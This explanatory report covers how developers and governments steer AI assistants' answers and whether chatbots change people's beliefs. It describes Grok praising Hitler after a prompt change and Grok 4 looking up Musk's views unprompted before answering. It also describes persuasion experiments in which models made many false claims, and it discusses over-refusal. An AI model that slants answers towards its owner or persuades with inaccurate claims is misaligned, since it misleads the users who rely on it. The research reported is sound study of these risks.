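Whoever runs an AI assistant can change its answers at several points, from the text used in the model's initial training to the advertisement beside a reply. These changes can take anywhere from a few minutes to months. A government can demand them from a developer. It can also influence models in countries where it has no authority by publishing large amounts of its own text on the web.

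### Six means of steering

| Means | Time to take effect | Precision | Can outsiders detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Months | Low | Rarely, unless the data are public |
| Post-training | Days to weeks | Moderate | They can measure a slant, but seldom its cause |
| System prompt | Minutes | High, with side effects | Often, if users get the model to repeat it |
| Ranking of retrieved sources | Minutes to days | High | Partly, if the answer lists its sources |
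| Refusals and filters | Minutes for a filter, weeks if trained in | High | Easily for a blunt refusal, hardly for an omission |
| Paid placement | Minutes | High | Easily if labelled, hardly if not |

These times are approximate. Changing the training data takes longest because a developer usually has to train the model again to add or remove a source. It is also hard to change only what the developer intends. A developer that deletes every page claiming that vaccines cause autism may end up with a model that can't explain why the claim is wrong. Few developers disclose such choices, but *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) does so for an open-weight model for European languages. The model's developers filtered Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law suppresses dissent on some subjects and the pages that remain mostly repeat the state's view. Their reason is defensible, but they still decided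 which Russian opinions the model would learn.

In post-training, a developer can adjust what a model says about one subject, such as abortion or the developer's own products. This may affect the model's answers on more subjects than the developer intended. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites earlier research in which a small number of ideologically slanted examples also shifted a model's positions on other topics.

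Changing how sources are ranked can alter answers as quickly as a new system prompt can, without changing the model. If the software never fetches a certain newspaper, the model can summarise the other pages faithfully and still give a one-sided answer. Readers can check the listed sources but can't see which ones the ranking program left out.

A developer can train a model to refuse, or run a separate program that blocks certain questions and answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) sent 646 politically sensitive topics to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 through the developer's own service, which sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Anyone can notice a block like that, but it is much harder to spot when an otherwise complete answer leaves out one event.

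OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and give advertisers no influence over the answers. Without such commitments, a drug company could pay for a mention in an answer about ibuprofen, and the reader would see only a recommendation. Researchers might notice that one brand had started to appear more often, but they couldn't see the payment.

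### Do models share their makers' views?

In the broadest comparison, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models from late 2024 about 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They first asked a model to tell them about someone, such as Edward Snowden. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of that person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They chose this method over opinion questionnaires because small changes in wording can change a model's answers to those. They also gave the figures 61 kinds of tag, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it, and averaged each model's scores for each tag.

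A single axis, running roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation. Teuken, a model built to reflect European values, and Google's Gemini were near the progressive end, and two models made for Arabic speakers were at the conservative end. Both the model's origin and the language of the question affected the answers. American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. With some exceptions, the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

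Models from the same country differed too. Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok towards figures associated with equality and sustainability, while Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. Among Chinese models, Baidu's was closer to official positions than Alibaba's, perhaps because Alibaba was competing for customers abroad.

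The paper's title is stronger than its method supports. Each model scored its own descriptions, so part of the difference between models could come from the scoring. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes, since most developers reveal too little about how they train their models. Their results show that models differ in ways that fit where they were made, but not that an owner chose any particular difference.

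### Slant that nobody chose

A model can favour one side without anyone intending it to. The web has more text from some groups than from others, and the people hired to rate answers have views of their own. Training a model to avoid offence may also make it more cautious about one side's arguments. Even a deliberate policy can have unintended results. In 2024, Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive ones. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists this episode among the concerns about developers' interventions after pre-training.

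Refusals are ambiguous for the same reason. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked about political figures in Russian, which looks like deliberate caution in their home country. But the model from the French developer Mistral refused most often in Arabic, and Claude and GPT refused more in Chinese. Some of these replies counted as refusals only because the model said it didn't know the person.

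Better evidence of intent would be a written instruction, a sudden change on a known date, or a slant that appears only where the owner has something to gain. Outsiders rarely have a written instruction, and they can find the other two only by repeating the same questions over time.

Developers now test their own models for political slant. In October 2025 OpenAI reported results from about 500 questions on 100 topics, some worded neutrally and others in loaded terms. It said its newest models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors, and fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias. A month later Anthropic published a test that used paired requests from opposing political sides, such as an essay for a policy and one against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides evenly in 94 percent of pairs, compared with 97 percent for Gemini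 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Each company designed the test used on its own product and had a model grade the answers, which is a reason for some caution about the scores.

In 2025, the political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. The respondents perceived nearly all the models as leaning left on a majority of the questions. The perceived slant shrank when the researchers told the models to be neutral, so a system prompt can reduce a slant as well as create one.

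Buyl and colleagues doubt that any test can establish neutrality, because people with different politics disagree about where the neutral point is. They would prefer many models with known leanings to one official standard. A model could also score exactly midway between left and right on these tests and still favour the company that trained it, because the tests don't check for that.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

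xAI's Grok provides the best-documented cases of deliberate changes to a popular assistant. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line, and one of its senior engineers blamed a new employee who had added it without asking.

On 14 May, Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked it about baseball or software. xAI said somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular answer on a political subject. The company then published its system prompts so that the public could see later changes.

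In July xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could back them up. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI deleted posts, withdrew the instruction and apologised. It said Grok had copied extremist posts by other users because older instructions to match the tone of the conversation it was replying to had been back in use for 16 hours.

That month, users also noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. Nothing in the published instructions called for this. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. If so, an owner's opinions can influence a model's answers without anyone ordering it, even when the company publishes the prompt.

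The first two changes were aimed at a narrow subject, but the second also affected conversations about other subjects, and the third was so general that nobody could have predicted its effects. Users caught each problem quickly, partly because Grok replies in public on X. People who talk to an assistant in private can't compare its answers as easily. This list also includes only the changes that somebody noticed, and a more careful operator might have avoided detection.

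### Grokipedia

On 27 October 2025 xAI released Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers politically biased. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the articles. xAI therefore controls both the writing and the choice of sources, whereas thousands of volunteers argue about both in public on Wikipedia.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared the launch version of Grokipedia with Wikipedia and found that much of it derived from Wikipedia's text. Articles on elected officials and controversial subjects had changed more than the rest. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable or have blacklisted than Wikipedia did, including dozens of citations to sites such as the white-supremacist forum Stormfront.

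By September 2026 Grokipedia relied less on Wikipedia's wording. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compares 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts, all collected that month, and classifies nearly 600,000 citations by type of source. Academic works made up about 27 percent of Wikipedia's citations and about 10 percent of Grokipedia's. News made up 43.5 percent of Wikipedia's and 30.9 percent of Grokipedia's. Material from private individuals, such as tweets and personal blogs, made up a share nearly five times as large on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, and publications from campaign groups and think tanks a share 2.7 times as large. Grokipedia also gave fewer references, with 21.8 per 1,000 words compared with Wikipedia's 34.

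These categories don't measure accuracy, since a blog can be right and a journal article wrong. Two models assigned the same category to 82 percent of a test sample, and human coders struggled to classify many of the rest. The difference in sources also varies a lot by topic. The two articles on Switzerland use nearly the same mix of sources, while the pairs on the Holocaust and the American Revolutionary War are among those that differ most. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, thinks Wikipedia could still learn from Grokipedia, because AI is good at finding facts in obscure parts of the internet.

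Nobody has shown that Musk or his staff picked these sources one by one. A model that searches the open web will find more press releases and blogs than paywalled journal articles, whatever its owner believes. Still, xAI designed the process and, unlike the public, can change it.

Other companies' assistants have begun to cite Grokipedia. Early in 2026 the marketing firm Ahrefs found it cited in about 263,000 of ChatGPT's answers to 13.6 million prompts, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns*. The same answers cited English Wikipedia about 2.9 million times. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot each cited Grokipedia in fewer than 9,000 answers, and Perplexity in two. Another firm, Profound, put Grokipedia's share of ChatGPT's daily citations at 0.02 percent at most, far below what Ahrefs' count suggests. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia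 vs Wikipedia* (2026) quotes later Ahrefs counts of 356,200 citations for Grokipedia and 24.9 million for Wikipedia. These may cover a different set of assistants, so comparing them with the earlier counts can't establish a trend, but Wikipedia is clearly still cited far more.

Even a few citations can matter on subjects that few other pages cover. Divya (2026) reports, in *When AI cites AI! ChatGPT starts citing Elon Musk's Grokipedia for answers*, that GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in a Guardian test, on subjects such as the ownership of an Iranian foundation. ChatGPT repeated claims about the Iranian government's links to a telephone company that were stronger than Wikipedia's, and a claim about a British historian that the Guardian had already debunked. It didn't cite Grokipedia on the well-known subjects for which critics had attacked the site. Someone who avoids Grok because they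 distrust its owner may therefore still encounter Grok's claims in ChatGPT.

### China regulates answers by law

Governments can impose legal requirements on every provider in their territory. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms national unity. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

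A 2024 technical standard sets out how to test for this. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and must show that its model refuses at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The second limit suggests that the regulators know an overcautious company could easily make its model useless by having it refuse too many questions.

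Tests of Chinese models show that the rules affect their answers, but unevenly. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scored models out of ten in both Chinese and English on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. All six Chinese models failed. MiniMax M2 scored five in Chinese and six in English, while Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both. DeepSeek's earlier chat model had scored five in Chinese, and R1 wrote in its reasoning that it must convey the One China principle accurately. The paper infers that better reasoning comes with more thorough censorship. That is possible, but two models from one company are too few to show it, and DeepSeek may have trained R1 differently. The results also can't be generalised to other subjects, because all ten questions were about a single dispute.

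*R1dacted* (2025) examined censorship in R1 and then put the same 10,030 prompts to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. QwQ clearly refused only 13, most of them about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Two companies under the same law had produced very different models. A model that rarely refuses may still be under official influence, because it can answer with the government's version, as Alibaba's Qwen3 Max did on some of the Taiwan questions.

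The law covers services offered to the public in China. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's parameters, users abroad also get whatever behaviour the developer trained into it, but not the filters that run on the company's servers. Other people can then try to train that behaviour out. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China.

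### American rules for what the government buys

The United States sets conditions on the language models that federal agencies buy, but has no comparable law on what assistants may tell the public. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order entitled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the models agencies buy to be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", meaning accurate and open about uncertainty. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

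In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. Vendors must supply documents about the model and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. The order lets agencies allow for technical limits and let vendors comply by disclosing information such as the system prompt. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor won't comply, it can make the vendor pay for removing the system.

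A company can refuse these terms and lose only the government's business. But training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so a change made for federal agencies may reach the company's other customers too. The order also illustrates Buyl and colleagues' warning that governments can abuse a vague standard of neutrality. Its example of a dogma to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion, which reflects one side's view in a current political dispute. However, a duty to disclose instructions lets outsiders check them, and supporters of either side could use it.

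Officials can also apply pressure without making a rule. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded internal documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because, he said, their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Microsoft's chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents. Sending such a letter takes little effort, and a company may find it easier to adjust its model than to argue. If the company does so quietly, there is no order for a court to review and nothing for journalists to report.

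### Can a company refuse a government?

Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disputed who could limit the military's use of Claude while negotiating a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 the president told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries. Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. The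 Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran a month later.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she accepted that the Pentagon could pick any supplier, but found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She also found that Anthropic had no secret access to models already installed in national security systems.

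On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority did not dispute Judge Lin's conclusions or doubt Anthropic's good intentions. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), they held that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the installed model. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

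This reasoning treats a developer's power to steer its model as a danger to the customer. It could apply to almost any closed model, since every developer trains its model and most update it. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it doesn't ban the company from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

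So far, a rich American company has been able to refuse the government's demands, but it lost a contract and some customers and spent most of a year in court. A smaller developer, or one that sells mainly to the government, might have given in, and a company in a country without independent courts would have had nowhere to sue. The dispute was over how the military could use a model. A demand to change the answers ordinary users get would face a stronger free-speech defence in the United States.

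### Writing for the models

A government can influence what a model says without controlling its developer if the government's text is in the training data. Waight and colleagues traced this route in six studies, five of them on China. They gathered about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, and searched for matching passages in CulturaX, a public training collection built from the web. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX (1.64 percent) matched, 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, up to 24 percent matched. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

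They then looked for traces in commercial models, whose training data is secret. Given the first half of a distinctive state phrase, the models completed it 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

To test whether training data changes a model's answers, researchers continued the pre-training of Llama 2, a small open-weight model, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles from state-controlled news, the model answered more favourably about China's government than the original did in almost 80 percent of comparisons when asked in Chinese. Other state-controlled news had a weaker effect, and ordinary web text had the weakest. The original model called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it called China a democracy. Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese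 text before, so the same articles would probably have less influence on a large model trained on much more text.

The commercial models followed the same pattern. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about Chinese politics without knowing which language each question had been in. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was about half. The last study covered 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere. In countries where the press was less free, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than answers in English.

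This last result is only a correlation, and people in those countries may write about their rulers differently for other reasons. The experiment with Llama makes the training-data explanation more plausible. Messing, a co-author, reran the studies on current models and found the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Good Authority, a political science site, shows the same relationship for GPT-5.5.

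Waight and colleagues think that this influence has so far been mostly unintentional, because the state wrote its articles for people. They worry that governments will now write for models on purpose. In 2024 the French agency Viginum exposed Portal Kombat, its name for a network of more than 190 sites that republished pro-Russian material in many languages. Few people visit these sites, so some researchers suspect that they are meant for crawlers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of its tests. Researchers writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that August found that chatbots did so in only about 5 percent of their tests, mainly on questions that reliable sources had hardly covered. They concluded that the chatbots lacked good pages to draw on for those questions,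 and they saw little sign of successful manipulation.

State media can also reach a model's answers through retrieval. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that seven AI systems had no general preference for state media after adjusting for each outlet's traffic. But in 16 countries, when people asked in their national language about their own country's outlets, the systems cited state-controlled media 1.65 times as often as commercial media with similar traffic. State outlets got about the share of citations that their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets got only 61 percent of theirs. This may be partly because commercial publishers use paywalls and block crawlers, while states that want readers make their articles free. A developer could offset this by giving independent outlets more weight, but that would also be a way of steering what the model says.

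### What limits steering

Users can leave if they catch a company steering them, but there is little evidence that they do. ChatGPT uninstalls rose in February 2026, but the rise coincided with news of a military partnership, not with slanted answers. Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 led to an apology and worldwide publicity, yet six days after the posts the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Employers and governments may tolerate failures that would drive private users away.

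Crude steering also makes a product worse. Users who ask about baseball and get an answer about South Africa are badly served, whatever their politics, and so are users of a model that refuses every question containing a politician's name. This gives companies a reason to keep any steering narrow and infrequent, which limits its effect but also makes it harder to detect.

Competitors and researchers can expose a slant by asking several models the same question. Open-weight models help because anyone can test them at length without the developer's permission. Competition may also improve an existing source. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies in which pages with a Grokipedia counterpart received more human editing afterwards, especially where the two versions differed most.

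Small biases take much more work to find. Suppose an assistant recommends its owner's product in 55 percent of comparisons with an equally good competitor, when it should do so in half. A researcher would need about 780 comparisons to have a four-in-five chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level. No ordinary user makes that many, but a program can run them in an afternoon. Detecting bias becomes much harder if the assistant draws on each person's mail and past conversations, because the researcher can't reproduce the answers that other people get.

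## Do people's beliefs follow what AI systems tell them?

Controlling an assistant's answers gives power over beliefs only if readers come to agree with those answers and still agree later. In experiments, talking for about ten minutes with an AI system that argues for a position typically moves people's opinions by 2 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the subject and the model. Most of the shift fades within months. In nearly all of these experiments, participants were recruited to have the conversation, and a campaign can't count on people having one.

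### Conversations meant to persuade

The largest experiments took place in Britain. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults discuss a total of 707 political issues with 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. The researchers estimated that a model that combined the most persuasive settings would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants had kept 36 to 42 percent of the change.

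Chatbots have moved opinions about American presidential candidates less than opinions on some other votes. Two months before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues gave more than 2,300 Americans a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In experiments with 1,530 participants in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) also reports double-digit shifts on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Americans had probably already heard most of the arguments about Trump, but few of those about psychedelics. About a third of the effect on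 candidate preference lasted a month. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of votes.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a chat about a non-political subject, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, didn't significantly improve the debaters' results. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters in the paper's first two studies did better than the average AI.

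The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to replies of human length and speed, it no longer outperformed the coached debaters.

In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and the AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points.

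| Experiment | Comparison group | Immediate shift | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% after a month (GPT-4o) |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Chatbot for the rival candidate | 2–3 points | About a third after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI | Non-political chat | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
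| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, humans | Non-political chat | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero |

People can change their opinions without changing what they do. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable immediate effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, so a three-point shift in opinion is a poor predictor of how people will vote.

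### Do the largest developers persuade best?

The 2025 experiments suggest that having the most chips gives a company only a small advantage in persuasion. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points of persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. In a method that a modest organisation could copy, the researchers also used a second model, trained on earlier conversations, to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o.

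Giving a model the user's opinions and personal details also helped less than many people fear, adding less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear gain from conversation either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message. Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger British sample could detect differences that a smaller study would miss. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found that static messages written by language models also changed attitudes in three experiments with 4,829 people in total.

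The owner of a popular assistant therefore has an advantage in its audience rather than in persuasive skill, which others largely share. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, though traditional methods still reach large numbers of people more effectively. A campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, while ChatGPT's users already come to ask questions.

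### More claims, fewer of them true

In the 2025 experiments, models were more persuasive when they made a greater number of checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional shift in participants' views. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. But the settings that produced more claims also tended to produce more false ones. When told to supply information, the newer GPT-4o got 62 percent of its claims right, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. At the most persuasive settings, models made 22 claims per conversation and nearly 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with averages of under 6 claims and 16 percent inaccurate.

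Making false claims doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive in itself. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. Waldron reports that David Rand, a senior author of both Lin's study and the 2025 British one, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones.

Participants in the 2026 study showed little sign of noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and they felt they had learned a lot as often after inaccurate claims as after accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend less on its audience than on whoever builds and deploys it. If so, audiences are a weak check on an owner who wants the AI to give a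 particular answer.

### Slant in everyday tasks

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested a more ordinary use of AI assistants than political argument. The study gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden liberal, conservative or neutral instructions, and didn't tell them it might be biased. In one task, participants used it to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About four-fifths began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6 percent asked for the model's opinion.

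Opinions still moved towards the model's slant. On subjects that liberals usually support, the odds of a larger shift to the right were about four times as high for people who used the conservative model as for people who used the neutral one. In a second task, participants acted as mayors and divided a budget. Democrats who consulted the conservative model took 5.7 percentage points of the budget away from education and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who consulted the liberal model took 6.6 points from public safety and gave 5 more to education.

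Participants who noticed the bias changed their opinions as much as those who didn't, while those who said they knew more about AI changed theirs slightly less. The neutral model also shifted participants from both parties leftwards on the liberal subjects, so a company can influence users without meaning to. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had about 50 people, and the study measured opinions only straight after the conversation. The influence would probably be smaller on familiar subjects.

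Writing assistants can also suggest opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested favourable text, some had one that suggested unfavourable text, and others wrote without help. Both the posts and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards the assistant's side. Fisher and colleagues describe the wider evidence on such suggestions as mixed. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), an assistant suggested better ways to phrase messages in political arguments. People became more willing to let opponents speak, but their views on policy stayed the same. Assistants may therefore change opinions when they suggest arguments but not when they only help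 with tone.

### Search rankings and social feeds

The order of search results can affect people's opinions even when the pages themselves stay the same. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect*, gave 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India a mock search engine. Some saw results with pages favouring one candidate ranked at the top, while a comparison group saw a balanced order. In several experiments, the biased order raised the number who preferred the favoured candidate by 20 percent or more. Some of the American participants were judging an Australian election they knew almost nothing about. The effect was smaller among Indian voters during a real campaign.

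Field experiments on social feeds give conflicting results. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-month experiment, run with Meta around the 2020 US election, on more than 40,000 consenting Facebook and Instagram users. A randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the feed that Meta's software ranked. The first group spent less time on the platforms, but its political attitudes didn't measurably differ from the other group's.

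Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a similar experiment with nearly 5,000 American users of X in 2023. Over seven weeks, people who switched from the newest-first feed to X's ranked feed became more conservative on several current issues, including the war in Ukraine. People who switched from the ranked feed to the newest-first feed didn't become less conservative. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was off. Neither switch changed party loyalty. The two studies' results may differ because of the platforms, the period or the ranking software. The Meta study also tested only switching ranking off, which had no comparable effect on X either.

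### Correcting false beliefs

The same abilities can make people better informed. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A model then argued against it over three rounds of messages. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, compared with a group that discussed something unrelated, and the effect was still present two months later. Waldron describes a later study in which the arguments worked even when people thought a human expert had written them, so the content of the arguments seems to have mattered more than the authority of AI. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI led people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

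Suspicion weakens these corrections. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the view most economists hold with participants who had chosen a misconception as true. It persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a warning shown before the conversation offered some protection. Fisher and colleagues found no such protection among people who spotted the bias for themselves, perhaps because they noticed it only after the answers had affected them. Distrust of assistants makes it harder for their owners to steer people, but a general warning could also make people distrust accurate corrections.

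### From a survey to a society

Experiments differ from ordinary life in ways that mostly make AI look more powerful. Recruits in the 2026 British study talked for a median of 14 minutes, but outside a study they could have closed the window or looked at something else. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* says it is unclear how many people would hold such demanding political discussions voluntarily. Similarly, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) says committed partisans may never seek out the chatbots used in the study to reduce hostility between parties.

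The experiments also lacked rival messages. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, people in the comparison group watched a video unrelated to politics or looked at a blank page. During a campaign, the same people might have watched a debate or talked to a neighbour. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the right comparison is whatever people would otherwise have been doing. If an assistant replaces a partisan website, a slanted answer may leave the reader with more moderate views. Most experiments also cover one issue at a time, so they can't show whether people's general outlook would change.

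Participants in Lin's study, however, knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Someone who asks an AI about covenant marriage expects a description and may be less guarded than they were.

Few studies follow people who use assistants in their own lives. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) explains that chatbot companies hold much of the necessary data, and that conversation records alone can't show whether an answer changed someone's belief. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that after the result of a US presidential election, the share of real conversations about politics rose by 3.9 percentage points among American users and by 1 point elsewhere. Events do prompt people to discuss politics with assistants, but this doesn't show how the answers affected their views.

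*Tailored to you* (2026) brought participants back for repeated sessions with a chatbot. In every group, people came to see it as more competent and useful and felt closer to it. They also told it more about themselves. Growing trust could make later answers more persuasive, but the study does not show whether any of these changes caused another.

### How much would three points matter?

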